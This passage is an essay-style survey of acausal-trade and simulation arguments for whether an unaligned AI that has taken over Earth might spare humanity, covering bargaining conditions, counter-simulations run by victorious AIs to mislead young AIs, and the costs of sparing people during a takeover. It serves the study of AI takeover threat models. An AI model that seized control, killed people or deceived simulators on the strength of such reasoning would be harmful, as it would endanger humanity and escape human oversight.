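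For the Hail Mary, Bostrom suggested keeping the programs specified by different alien AIs securely apart and letting them negotiate a joint proposal. In his later draft on the cosmic host, he lists several ways of weighting votes, including by person, by civilisation and by unit of free energy, and says we shouldn't simply impose whichever seems fairest to us. An agent in a simulation can't host real negotiations between operators it has never met. It would have to imagine the negotiations, which would require knowing what the operators want and how much power each has.

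For a trade, the agent can use a narrower description and serve whoever decides on the reward. If the ten operators vote, it should do what would win the vote. If each contributes from their own share, it should add up what each would give in return for a given act, so three operators with large shares might outweigh seven with small ones. The right choice then depends on a fact about how the operators have organised themselves, which the agent has no obvious way to discover.

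An agent could also compromise between the goals its possible partners might have. Bostrom imagines that we want to fill the world with duck-like things but can't decide whether this means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like ducks. An AI that gives weight to both might find a design that does nearly as well on each as a design made for that one alone. An agent unsure whether the operators want the planet left alone or built on could leave half of it alone and build on the other half. But this fails if the operators who want the planet left alone would give nothing in return for half of it.

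### No simulator at all

If the agent is in base reality, nobody is simulating it. Taken literally, the instruction then requires nothing, and an agent with no other goal would have no reason to act. Bostrom's AI avoids this because the porous value only supplements another goal, U₁. If no alien AI qualifies, that part of its utility has no effect and it pursues U₁.

The literal reading would also ruin the trade, because the simulators hope to win the compliance of agents in base reality, where no one fits the description. Those agents have a reason to comply only while they can't rule out being simulated. For the trade to work, an agent in base reality would have to serve whoever *would* be running its world if it were a simulation. There may be many candidates, none of them its actual simulator, so the agent has to weight them by likelihood.

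### What evidence has to supply

The agent can settle some of the five items that a trade must specify just by narrowing its description of the partner. It could resolve to serve "whoever runs this simulation and would give me something I value in return for doing what they want". Anyone who fits this description will give the agent something it values, and will do so because of how the agent acts. The agent doesn't need to know what it will receive.

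But adding conditions to a description doesn't create anyone who meets them. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of being in a simulation left only a 2% chance of having a simulator who rewards the act. If only half of those simulators can provide real matter as the reward, and the agent wants nothing else, the chance of having a suitable simulator falls to 1%.

The agent can't work out which act to perform from the description alone. "Whatever they would reward" defines what would make an act the right one, but not whether to leave a planet alone or build on it. To decide that, the agent needs evidence about the simulators' motives, unless the possible demands take so few resources that it can satisfy them all. The reward required also depends on evidence. That fall from 2% to 1% doubles it, from 40 to 80 times what the agent would give up by performing the act in base reality, and the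 agent can calculate this only after it has put numbers on who might be simulating it and what they would offer.

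## The view that one can trade with a whole population of possible partners

An agent that doesn't know who its simulator is may be able to trade without finding out. It can treat everyone who might exist as a possible partner and give each a little, with the amount depending on how likely that partner is to exist and to give something back. The agent still needs estimates, but only for the population as a whole, much as an insurer needs to know how many houses burn down each year but not which ones.

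### Agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, set out a simple model of such a trade in *Acausal trade* (2017), a series of forum posts. Each agent has its own room and exists only with some probability. It also has a utility function, a numerical measure of how far its wants are satisfied. It can act only in its own room, where it can give up some utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, which are occupied, or what the occupants want. Armstrong leaves infinite worlds aside and assumes that a fair deal benefits both sides equally.

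Suppose two agents can each help the other, but with diminishing returns. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, it must give up x units of its own utility for each further unit. If both agents are certain to exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1, because beyond that point it would give up more than the other gained. Each agent then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

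If each agent thinks the other exists only with probability q, every unit it gives brings back q units on average, so it stops giving when the cost of another unit reaches q. It has then given q units at a cost of q²/2 and expects q² in return, a net gain of q²/2. If q is 1/2, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it would be if the partner were certain to exist, although the chance of having a partner has only halved. If q is 1/10, the gain falls to a hundredth. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. Doubts about what the partner wants, or whether it will keep the bargain, have the same effect.

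A large population can make up for this. Suppose there are 10,000 possible partners, each with a 1% chance of existing, and that helping one doesn't make it harder to help another. The agent gives each of them 0.01 and loses 0.5 in total by doing so. About 100 of them exist and give it 0.01 each, so it receives 1 and gains 0.5, as much as it would from one partner certain to exist. Trade is still worthwhile, but the agent would have gained 50 from 100 partners certain to exist, so not knowing which partners exist removes 99% of the possible gain.

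Armstrong also describes a deal that avoids the double decrease, in which the agents would negotiate before any of them knew whether it would exist. In the two-agent case, each would promise to give the full 1 if it existed, and the value of the deal would fall only in proportion to q. But an agent that does exist, and thinks its partner has a 10% chance of existing, would lose 1/2 for an expected return of 0.1. Armstrong sets such deals aside because he thinks an agent owes nothing to the agents it might have been. A follower of UDT, who asks which policy looked best before any observations, has more reason to honour such a deal.

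### Unusual agents and awkward goals

Distant agents in this model know nothing about any particular agent. They have only statistics on how often life arises and what kinds of mind it produces. An unusual agent can't tell them that it exists, so few of them will do anything for it. Its existence is evidence that its kind is not so rare. Only agents of the same kind have this evidence, so it will trade mostly with them.

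An unusual agent also has less reason to give. Armstrong imagines that humans choose one person to decide what to do with all their resources, and happen to choose someone whose way of making decisions has nothing in common with anyone else's. Distant agents have based their treatment of humanity on typical humans. This person's decisions don't affect that treatment, so he can keep everything and humanity will still receive the same amount. If every agent were unusual enough, there might be no acausal trade at all.

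An agent's goals also affect how well it can trade. In Armstrong's example, an agent that likes staples and another that likes green things can both make green staples. An agent that wants more green and one that wants less can offer each other little except to hold back. Goals that count a total are easy to serve, because anyone anywhere can add to the total. An agent that wants the average happiness in the universe to be high is much harder to help, since additional happy people may lower the average. Each side must also expect the other to exist. If an agent's best potential partners believe that agents like it are rare, they will give it very little.

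A simulator can observe the agents it simulates, so an unusual agent that is already in a simulation can still earn a reward. But simulators choose which worlds to run, and Armstrong suspects that they have less reason to simulate unusual agents because they would learn little from them.

### One's own choice as evidence

An agent also needs some reason to think that partners who exist will cooperate. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, finds one in a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The organiser sends twenty people the same letter, telling them they were chosen because they think alike about such puzzles. Each can either add $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19 or take $5. If they all give, each wins $38, and if they all take, each wins $5. A player who expects the others to reason as he does should give, just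 as an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against its copy.

A large enough universe probably contains many civilisations whose members think about such choices the way we do but want different things. Oesterheld argues that if we serve their values while giving up little of our own, that is evidence that they are doing the same for us. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It doesn't require anyone to simulate anyone else, or to check afterwards what the others did.

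Suppose that n agents all decide alike. Each can produce b units of value for itself, or B units for each of m others chosen at random from the n. If all of them help, any one agent has a chance of m/n of being among the beneficiaries of each helper, so from n helpers it expects

n × (m/n) × B = mB.

Helping is therefore better when mB exceeds b. The size of the population does not affect this condition. Neither does the number of agents outside the population who refuse to help, because the agent's choice is not evidence about them.

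Oesterheld adds that an agent needn't restrict its help to those who can return it. Helping those who can't gives it evidence that agents it cannot help are helping it. A simulated agent could benefit from this, since it may have nothing its simulator can use.

The calculation assumes that everyone is in the same position. When positions differ, agents who reason alike may not know how much to give. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three people can send each other pieces of cake but can't communicate. The first has a vanilla cake and a strawberry cake and likes vanilla twice as much. The second has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Everyone is better off if the first ends up with two vanilla cakes and one strawberry, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely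 many other divisions would also leave everyone better off, and nothing in the situation determines which one to choose.

Oesterheld proposes that all correlated agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give each agent the same gain. If each utility function adds up the value of what happens in different universes, each agent can maximise the sum in its own universe without knowing what the others are doing.

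Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, or another outcome would be better for some of them and worse for none. But he warns against choosing the weights just by putting the utility functions on a common scale, because some agents could then end up worse off than with no deal. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. This solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so he thinks agents who reason alike might converge on it as a Schelling point.

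Treutlein also raises a difficulty that he doesn't claim to solve. An agent can't first work out what its choice implies about the others' choices and then choose, because the others are trying to work out the same thing about it. Symmetry makes the answer obvious in the game with the letters, but an agent and its simulator are in very different positions, so it is much less clear what one's choice implies about the other's.

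### Estimating what the others value

To maximise the weighted sum, an agent must estimate what correlated agents across the universe want. Oesterheld suggests basing this estimate on the study of biological and cultural evolution, which helps explain people's moral views, and on the values of people who accept this kind of reasoning. He doesn't expect a detailed account of extraterrestrial morality, but humans manage to help one another even though few can describe their own values in detail.

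Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a small mistake about someone's values can make an attempt to serve them nearly worthless. For example, an AI that knew everything about human values except that people get bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. Oesterheld thinks this exaggerates the danger, and that a mistake matters less when the agent is trying to help a population, because an agent that gets one species' values wrong may still satisfy another's.

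How often this happens depends on how values are distributed. If they form a few tight clusters with nothing in between, an agent that misjudges its partners' values will usually help nobody. If they fill a continuous region, it will help beings slightly different from those it had in mind. Oesterheld leans towards a continuous region. Religions and nations form clusters on Earth, but partly through accidents of history, which will have been different on other planets. He suggests that mixtures missing on Earth exist elsewhere, such as a book much like the Bible that requires people to fast during Ramadan.

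An agent can ignore values it can't serve. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs and whose bodies could not exist under our physical laws. We could do nothing for them, so it makes no difference what they want or how they make decisions.

As with Lee's argument for kindness to the weak, however, evolution is a poor guide if many of the others are AIs.

### How beliefs affect the gain

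Treutlein's model sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. An agent's own type is evidence about which types are common, so different types can have different beliefs about the population. If the population is very large, an agent gets almost everything it values from distant agents, including others of its own type. When there are only two types, a deal benefits an agent if

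(probability of the other type) × (what each of them gives) > (probability of its own type) × (what each of its own type gives up).

The agent's losses include the sacrifices of everyone of its type, because they all make the same choice. An agent that is certain everyone shares its values has nothing to gain from trade.

The gain shrinks as the other type becomes less probable, and how fast it shrinks depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value. When value grows with the square root of resources, so that a hundred times the resources are worth ten times as much, Treutlein finds roughly the double decrease that Armstrong described. The gain shrinks more slowly when value grows with the logarithm of resources, an assumption he takes from Eric Drexler's work on the benefits of cooperation. The table gives an example in which every agent has a million units to divide between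 the two types' goals, and agents of each type assign the same probability to the other type. In the logarithmic case, x units are worth log(1 + x).

| Probability that a distant agent is of the other type | Gain from trade, square root | Gain from trade, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 90% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.005% | 0.6% |

Someone who mainly wants some humans to survive in every universe values the first planet in each one far more than the millionth, so trade can be worthwhile for them even with unlikely partners. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values every planet equally and, as Lee observed, will give one up only in exchange for more than one elsewhere.

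### Sampling the goals of victorious AIs

Soares points out that unaligned AIs would have many different goals. This is also a problem for human winners who want to bargain for mercy in other worlds, because they can't see which AI won there. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi replies that they don't need to know, because they can simulate the creation of many AIs, record which goals result, and serve each goal in proportion to how often it appears.

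Let humans win in a share h of worlds, and let AIs with k equally common goals win in the rest. Each AI that wins gives up c to spare the humans in its world. In every world where humans win, they pay a total of R, divided equally among the k goals. AIs that want paperclips win in (1 − h)/k of all worlds, so sparing humans costs their goal (1 − h)c/k. In return the human winners contribute hR/k to it. The trade benefits these AIs if

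hR/k > (1 − h)c/k, or hR > (1 − h)c.

The condition does not depend on the number of possible goals. If h is 0.1 and c is one planet, R must exceed nine planets, whether there are two goals or two billion. Suppose there are a thousand worlds and a hundred goals. Humans win a hundred of the worlds, and each goal is held by nine AIs, which give up nine planets between them. If humans give ten planets in each world they win, they give 1,000 planets in total, or ten for each goal. The condition has the same form as Treutlein's, with the two shares in place of the two probabilities.

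The goals don't have to be equally common, as long as the humans' sample matches the true frequencies. If a goal appears in the sample half as often as it should, AIs with that goal need R to exceed 18. If the humans' method can never produce the goal, no value of R is large enough. Missing a goal by bad luck matters less, because an AI can't know this has happened and will go by how often such goals turn up on average.

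The result also assumes that an AI cares about its goal in other worlds as well as its own, and values planets in proportion to their number. The humans must also be able to predict which AIs would have spared people. Matolcsi worries that he may have the argument wrong, because acausal reasoning is difficult. If so, he would return to his original scheme, in which the simulators can ask the AI directly what it wants.

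Sampling only tells the simulators what the AI wants. The AI also has to know what the simulators want, and here it knows because they are human. If there were ten equally common kinds of simulator with different demands, the AI could devote a tenth of its sacrifice to each. Each kind would then give up resources in a tenth as many worlds and get a tenth as much in return, so the exchange rate would stay the same and the number of kinds wouldn't matter either. But the AI would have to sample its simulators as accurately as they sampled it. Human winners can sample AIs accurately because they know how people build them and have the resources to repeat the process many times. An AI that has only just taken over a planet has much less computing power, and it doesn't know what process produces simulators. It also couldn't divide its sacrifice if one simulator wanted the Earth left alone and another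 wanted it turned into housing.

### Which population to use

An agent has to decide which population to sample from before it can sample. Matolcsi prefers to deal first with the winners in nearby Everett branches, an idea he credits largely to a conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. The first set should be small, and its members should regard it as the obvious place to begin. His example is the branches that started to split on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose winners would include groups of humans and unaligned AIs. Their coalition could then add the winners in branches that split earlier, then partners from worlds where different facts hold, and eventually partners from worlds with different logic.

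Partners become harder to model as the set widens. The branches in the first set share their languages and their records up to the day of the split, and they have similar methods of building AI, so a winner in one can work out what the winners in the others are like. If the branches split 200 years ago, a winner would have to simulate two centuries of politics and technology leading up to the first AI, and if they split before humans evolved, it would have to simulate other species. Beyond that, Matolcsi admits he has no idea how to please someone who holds power in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

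Agreeing on who belongs to the set also becomes harder. Suppose one winner counts only branches that split after ChatGPT's release, while another, from a branch that split a few years before the release, uses an earlier cutoff. The second winner will make sacrifices for the first and get nothing back. If it foresees this, it will give less, and the double decrease will begin.

But the members of a narrow starting set may all have met the same fate. Soares suspects that the outcome on Earth is already largely settled. If humans win only when 75 even-odds quantum events all turn out in their favor, h is 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Even if the human winners gave away all 10²² stars within their reach, they could offer each losing branch only about a quarter of a star. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are this bad, and they might improve if one counts branches that split 200 years ago, as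 he would.

Widening the coalition step by step is also likely to favour partners who join early. Treutlein points out that in ECL any group can leave the general compromise and make its own deal, and he shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes gives a group reason to do so. He also shows that when two agents cooperate, a third can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, the first coalition might agree to break up every uninhabited planet for materials before it considers crystal people who want rocks left whole.

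An agent that follows Matolcsi's advice starts with the partners it can model best, which may not include its own simulator. This does not matter if the agent only hopes that winners in other branches will serve its goals there. But if it wants a reward for its conduct inside a simulation, it needs a further reason to think that its simulator is one of these partners. Matolcsi tries to provide one by arguing, from motive, that civilisations that survived the AI transition are the most likely to simulate it.

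### Free riders

Trade with a population gives each member a reason to take without giving. Wei Dai raised this problem in 2026, in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. There are too many civilisations for anyone to simulate them all, so each simulates only a sample and bases its trades on the statistics. Suppose there are a trillion civilisations, and each gives according to the average generosity it finds in a sample of a million. A civilisation that stops giving lowers the true average by at most a trillionth, so it keeps everything it would have given and still receives almost as much as before. If enough civilisations reason this way, the trade collapses.

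Tom Davidson, who started the discussion by arguing that worlds like ours are what acausal traders would simulate, replied that a larger population also contains more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average, however many there are. Each civilisation could then reward others individually, helping only those in its sample that it saw helping the civilisations *they* simulated. A civilisation that gave nothing would get no reward from any of its million or so simulators. Davidson thinks this arrangement would be stable once in place, but he isn't sure civilisations could reach it. He also suggests that a simulator could insert its own world into the simulations run by those it simulates, so that the trade runs in both directions.

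Davidson's rule takes a lot of computation to enforce. To see how a simulated civilisation treats the civilisations it simulates, the simulator has to run those inner simulations too, although it might need to check only a few. An average of a million can also hide large differences between civilisations. If simulators prefer typical worlds, unusual civilisations may hardly ever be simulated and can refuse to give at little risk.

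ECL provides a partial reply to Wei Dai that doesn't depend on checking. If a tenth of the trillion civilisations reason in the same way, one of them refusing is evidence that they all refuse, which would lower the average by up to a tenth. The only civilisations tempted to free ride are then those whose reasoning has little in common with anyone else's, like the person in Armstrong's example who controls humanity's resources. Nobody knows how many civilisations are in that position, and Wei Dai's worry is serious if most are.

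If civilisations adopted Davidson's rule, it would remove much of the difficulty about unknown simulators. An agent could earn its reward by treating the beings it simulates well, and it can examine what those beings want. It wouldn't need to know who was simulating it or what they valued. An AI that has just taken over a planet can't run such simulations yet, so its simulators would have to wait until it could, or judge it by how it treats the humans already there.

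## The view that the bargain depends on resources and not on simulations

The condition for trade with human winners is hR > (1 − h)c, where h is the share of worlds where humans win, R is what they give in return there, and c is what an AI elsewhere gives up by sparing people. The number of simulations the winners run doesn't affect this condition. Nate Soares thinks an AI will spare humans only if someone gives it more than their planet is worth to it, and that simulating the AI adds nothing to what it receives.

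### Whether simulations add anything

Soares made part of this argument in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), a reply to people who hoped that an AI following something like UDT would leave humanity a few stars out of a general tendency to cooperate. Such an AI cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma only because it gets more paperclips that way. It normally defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on what the AI does. People who release an AI without being able to tell how it will later behave are in the same position as the rock.

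Soares also considered a plan in which humans ask the AI for half of the universe and use that half to run many copies of it, rewarding them with 1% of the universe. The AI would refuse, even though it would think it was probably one of the copies, because refusing gives it a whole universe of paperclips and agreeing gives it only 0.51 of one. Running more copies doesn't change these totals.

In Matolcsi's ten-planet scheme, the reward comes from worlds where humans won without the AI's help, so humans there can offer the AI more than it gives up. Soares objected to this scheme in the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In his example, humans survive in one Everett branch in a billion and simulate a trillion AIs there, so that there are a thousand simulated AIs for every real one. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches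 would still take its whole universe, because everything the humans own is only a billionth of what it would give up. Soares withdrew the objection when he realised that he had misread the offer, which asks for only one planet and leaves the AI the rest. With 10²² stars in each surviving branch, humans could give up to ten trillion stars for each lost Earth. He still maintained that the number of simulations makes no difference.

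The algebra supports him. Let each winning civilisation simulate N takeovers and pay r planets to each simulated AI that spares the humans. The probability that a young AI is in one of these simulations is

q = hN / (hN + 1 − h).

Putting this into the condition for a single simulator, qr > (1 − q)c, gives

hNr > (1 − h)c.

N and r appear only as a product, R, the total that each winning civilisation gives. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred wins and each winner is willing to give 100 planets. It could run one simulation and give 100 planets, run ten and give ten planets for each, or run a thousand and give a tenth of a planet for each. The AI's probability of being in a simulation is then 1%, 9% or 91%. But in all three cases, the 99 real AIs give up 99 planets between them and the simulated ones receive 100 in total, so an AI that values planets in proportion to their number should accept.

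Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideal maximiser. He would still split the reward among many simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a human. Someone who ignores a 1% chance of a large reward may well act on a 91% chance of a small one. Running the simulations probably takes few resources compared with the planets, so splitting the reward would add little to the total. He also thinks there is about an even chance that the winners would have to run some simulations anyway, to find out what AIs want and which of them spare people. Ryan Greenblatt thinks any sufficiently accurate prediction would be enough, and that relying on one could avoid creating AIs that might suffer.

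An AI that isn't an ideal maximiser might also reject the whole argument. Matolcsi observes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never give up anything real for hypothetical simulators. An AI like this could take the planet even if sparing it would serve its goals better.

### Bushnaq's counter-simulations

Lucius Bushnaq expects victorious AIs to run simulations of their own. If the number of simulations does influence an AI, they could exploit this too, by running enough simulations to make a young AI think it is probably free to pursue its goals.

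Let p be the small share of worlds where humans win, and s the number of AIs that each winning human civilisation simulates. On average, there are then ps human-run simulations per world. If each victorious AI runs t simulations of its own, there are about t of these per world, because AIs win almost everywhere. The young AI's chance of being in a human-run simulation is therefore about ps/(ps + t). To hold this chance to some small value p′, a victorious AI needs to run about

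t = sp/p′

simulations. If humans win in one world in a thousand and run a million simulations there, each victorious AI needs only about 100,000 to bring the chance down to 1%. Bushnaq adds that these simulations can be short and crude, as long as they fool a young AI.

But the counter-simulations don't change how many planets each side gives. Suppose the humans give ten planets in each of their simulations. For every thousand worlds, they give ten million planets, and the 999 real AIs give 999 in total. A young AI with a 1% chance of being in a human-run simulation expects to gain 0.1 planets by sparing people. Its chance of being in base reality has also fallen, to about one in 100,000, so it expects to lose only 0.00001 planets. Bushnaq's move therefore works on an AI that acts on whichever hypothesis is most likely, but not on one that also considers how much is at stake under each.

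Bushnaq himself doubts that such an arms race would be necessary. A paperclip maximiser with a good decision theory would do whatever results in the most paperclips, so its decision should depend only on its chance of winning and on how many extra paperclips humans would give it if they won. He compares the situation to a fight over a chocolate pie. If Alice would win with probability 1 − p, she and Bob may agree to divide the pie without fighting, with Bob getting a share roughly proportional to p. Bob can't get a bigger share by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. Likewise, if the humans' share is enough for only one year of survival instead of a billion, they get one year.

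Matolcsi and Greenblatt reply that a share of roughly p could be enough. If p is one in a million, that share is about 10¹⁶ stars. Greenblatt thinks that one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing humans. He had earlier made a similar criticism of Soares's 2022 essay. He thought the essay was right about large fractions of the universe but failed to show that an AI would refuse to give up a tiny one.

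### How rare the winners might be

Soares doubts that p is anywhere near as high as one in a million. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of winning need not think that it wins in 20% of Everett branches. Suppose we think it equally likely that building a safe AI is manageable for a civilisation like ours or far too difficult. Humanity then wins in either nearly all the branches that start from today or almost none of them. If an AI has taken over, the task was more likely too difficult, in which case very few nearby branches contain people who can offer resources in exchange for our survival.

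Soares's figure of 75 even-odds quantum events is roughly the point at which winners can no longer give a star for each losing branch. If n such events must all go the right way, there are about 2ⁿ losing branches for each winning one. Winners who gave away all of their 10²² stars could give about 270 for each losing branch with 65 events, but less than a thousandth of a star with 85. With these figures, the break-even point for one star is 73 events, but Soares wasn't trying to be precise. He meant 75 as a threshold to compare with the number of lucky accidents that would have saved a particular group of people, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

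The number of surviving branches depends on when they separated from ours. People who can hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching have almost no surviving counterparts, because hardly any accident could still save them. A branch that separated fifty years earlier could easily have had better luck, since tiny accidents determine which people are born. But its inhabitants are different people, and they have many more lost civilisations to consider besides ours. Including branches that separated even earlier adds both survivors and lost civilisations. The widest group includes every species that ever evolved, some of which might be willing to rescue any other.

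Distant survivors also have to find out whom to rescue. Soares imagines a very well-run civilisation that survives in one branch in a billion. It could toss about 30 quantum coins to select one of the billion lost civilisations, then spend a millionth of its resources on that one. Averaged over all the branches, each lost civilisation would get the equivalent of ten million stars. But the rescuers can't see which civilisations really existed, so they have to choose from all the plausible ones, which Soares thinks might outnumber the real ones by a factor of 2⁵⁰ or far more. At 2⁵⁰, each real civilisation's share would fall to about a hundred-millionth of a star.

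Soares later withdrew this argument after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they worked through the details in private. An AI that can't tell whether its history is real or invented has reason to accept the trade as long as AIs in invented histories have the same mix of goals as real ones. Each goal then still receives resources in the right proportion, as it did when human winners sampled the goals of victorious AIs. Those offering the trade could also wait until a real species in their territory was about to launch an unaligned AI, and make the offer to that AI.

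Their disagreement about the 75 events was harder to settle. Matolcsi thinks the world is too chaotic for success to be that rare over several years. A war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips, or a government could legalise experiments that produce much cleverer people. Both could improve humanity's chances, and they don't depend on how hard it is to build a safe AI.

Greenblatt made a similar argument with numbers, using Soares's career in AI safety as the example. If the risk of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher had Soares never existed, then a single quantum event that decided whether he was born could change the odds by that amount, which is nearly four trillion times as large as 1/2⁷⁵. Over shorter periods, ten such events might save him a week of illness. One week in a twenty-year career is worth roughly a thousandth as much, or one in ten trillion.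 Multiplying by the 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten events go the right way gives about 1 in 10¹⁶, still millions of times as large as 1/2⁷⁵. Matolcsi concluded that anyone who really believed the odds were below 1/2⁷⁵ would do more good by buying bednets against malaria than by working on AI safety.

Soares answered that he didn't know whether he lived in a world where the outcome is still open, and his work may make a real difference, or in one that is already lost, where it makes none. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument averages over both kinds of world and that he wasn't sure how to make it exact. An average of 1 in 10¹⁶ is compatible with much worse odds in the lost worlds, the ones where the AI will have to decide whether to spare anybody. Soares's best guess was that saving us now would take more than 75 events in a lost world, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and didn't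 consider the point central to the disagreement.

The average may matter more to an AI that follows UDT, because a human victory might have seemed quite likely before the AI learned how hard the problem was. Greenblatt thinks the trade should work for such an AI even if no other branches exist, as long as the AI starts from reasonable probabilities. It would be trading with humans who might have won, much as the two sides trade in Lee's insurance deal.

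### The price of the Earth

A threshold of about 75 events also depends on the AI giving up no more than a star to spare humanity. Matolcsi asks for only a planet, but he recognises that the AI could lose much more by delaying its expansion. The fastest way to start conquering space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that protected Earth's inhabitants would have to start more slowly, and the expansion of space would carry some galaxies out of reach in the meantime.

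Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. The loss is greater if aliens are expanding towards us. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would have conquered the Earth by now. On that assumption, he estimates that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million.

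If an AI gives up a fraction c of its universe, winners in a universe of the same size can compensate it only if (2ⁿ − 1)c is less than 1. The table gives the largest whole number of events, n, for which they could do this using all their resources.

| What the AI gives up | Fraction of the reachable universe | Largest affordable number of even-odds events |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 10²² | 73 |
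| One year's delay, Ord's estimate | 1 in 5 billion | 32 |
| One year's delay, with aliens expanding towards us | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| Half the universe | 1 in 2 | 1 |

So delay makes it much easier for the trade to fail. If humans win in one branch in a billion, they easily have enough to trade for a star in every lost branch. But they would need ten times everything they own to compensate all the AIs for a year's delay, using Matolcsi's upper figure. Matolcsi says that trade becomes difficult at such odds. If humans win in half of all branches, the same compensation would take only about one part in 100 million of what they own. Matolcsi notes that 80 people could cover this if everyone alive today received an equal share of the universe, though the winners would have to offer somewhat more to make the deal attractive.

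The AI may lose less than this by sparing people. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to think for some time before it sends probes to places where it may lose control of them, and it could build its factories on Mars during that time. But other commenters think the AI could lose more. It might care less about resources the later it gets them. It might also fear that humans, if left alive, could build a rival AI. An asteroid could even destroy the AI if it stayed on one planet for an extra year.

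An AI would have to give up the most to spare people during the takeover itself. If it were racing others, it might use weapons of mass destruction if they offered the quickest way to win. Matolcsi's deductions for people killed would matter little to an AI that could lose its chance of conquering the universe. Greenblatt thinks that changing the AI's takeover plans would take much more than one part in ten million of its resources. A bargain on the terms Matolcsi suggests would therefore protect the people still alive once the AI is secure better than it would protect people during the takeover.

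### Other uses for the winners' resources

Human winners with enough resources to rescue other branches may still prefer to use those resources in their own branch. In a comment on his 2022 essay, Soares argued that they would gain nothing by trading half a universe of paperclips for half a universe of happy people, since they could fill the half meant for paperclips with happy people themselves. He also guessed that one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people in the same place can enjoy each other's company.

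One commenter replied that more company stops adding benefit long before that, and that two rooms of a trillion people each are practically as good as one room of two trillion. They would much rather have a certain utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and those they loved, than a 1% chance of anything at all. People with such preferences would want the kind of insurance that Lee described, but those who value each additional happy life equally would lose by giving up ten planets to get one.

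Another commenter suggested that building a new Earth in the winners' own universe would be a lot easier than trading with an AI to spare the old one. Soares similarly argues that if friendly civilisations elsewhere want more flourishing worlds, they can create them with the fewest resources where a friendly AI is already in charge. This is a good objection if the aim is to have as many happy worlds as possible. But Matolcsi wants to keep his friends and their children from dying, and he doesn't think a new Earth somewhere else would achieve that.

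### Competing buyers

The AI may also have better offers. Soares imagines an AI in another lost branch that will turn two of its planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns one of its own into staples. If the paperclip maximiser could have traded the Earth on those terms, sparing it means giving up two planets' worth of paperclips instead of one. But it has many other planets to trade, so the staple-maker competes for the Earth only if such AIs want nearly all of its planets. Matolcsi expects few of them to offer much for the Earth in particular, because they have nothing here that they wish to protect.

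Buyers from more common branches can offer more. One commenter imagined that in the Triassic, the reptile lineage that includes crocodiles had a 20% chance of building an AI that shared its values. Perhaps 5% of worlds would produce humans, and humans would build such an AI in only 0.01% of all worlds. The reptiles' descendants would then control 2,000 times as much as ours, and an AI looking for trading partners would have more reason to find out what they wanted. Matolcsi replied that these descendants might not care much about their less intelligent relatives in our world, whereas human winners would include people who had lived through the danger. Like a rival simulator, a powerful buyer threatens the bargain only if it wants something incompatible with sparing humans.

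Simulators are potential buyers too, but Soares thinks they care about too many things. They would have to divide what they are willing to spend on our world among giant gold obelisks and every other goal they might have, and he is not sure enough would be left to buy humans a star system. This is the same dilution problem as before, and a rich enough buyer with a strong interest in humans could overcome it.

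Soares's best guess is that if anyone does trade for our survival, it will be a coalition of kind aliens. Greenblatt proposed a similar arrangement as a form of insurance, in which evolved species that succeed would give up resources to rescue those that fail. Even if evolved life controls only a thousandth of all resources, it could offer AIs the equivalent of one part in 100 million of what they have by giving up about one part in 100,000 of its own. Soares thinks each surviving member would have to contribute more than this, because many members may fail for the same reasons and leave few to rescue the rest. The insurers might also need fewer resources to simulate the lost civilisation in their own territory than to persuade a distant AI to spare it.

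In the simplest version, an AI could scan human brains before killing everyone and store the scans in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. This involves no other universes and no acausal trade. Soares argues that the ten-planet scheme amounts to a sale of this kind. In that scheme, the simulators hide, wait for the AI to give up one star for the humans, and then reward it with two. They could instead reveal themselves at once, buy the humans for one star, and add a second as a gift, and everyone would end up with the same things.

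An AI that sells humans to the highest bidder doesn't have to know who its simulators are, or whether it has any. But it must estimate what all the possible buyers together would offer for each thing it might do with the humans, which depends on who the buyers are and what they want. For example, one buyer might offer more for a few stored minds than others would for a living planet.

The buyer's identity matters even more to the humans. Human winners would presumably let them go on living as they wished. Aliens might buy them out of compassion, or to change them into creatures the aliens like. Soares therefore expects any future we got this way to be strange more often than pleasant. He also notes that people who say they would rescue lost aliens rarely make this conditional on whether those aliens would have rescued us, which he takes as a sign that most rescuers would act on their own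 values and not to keep a bargain. He later conceded that the share acting out of obligation was not negligible, though his earlier arguments had implied it was.

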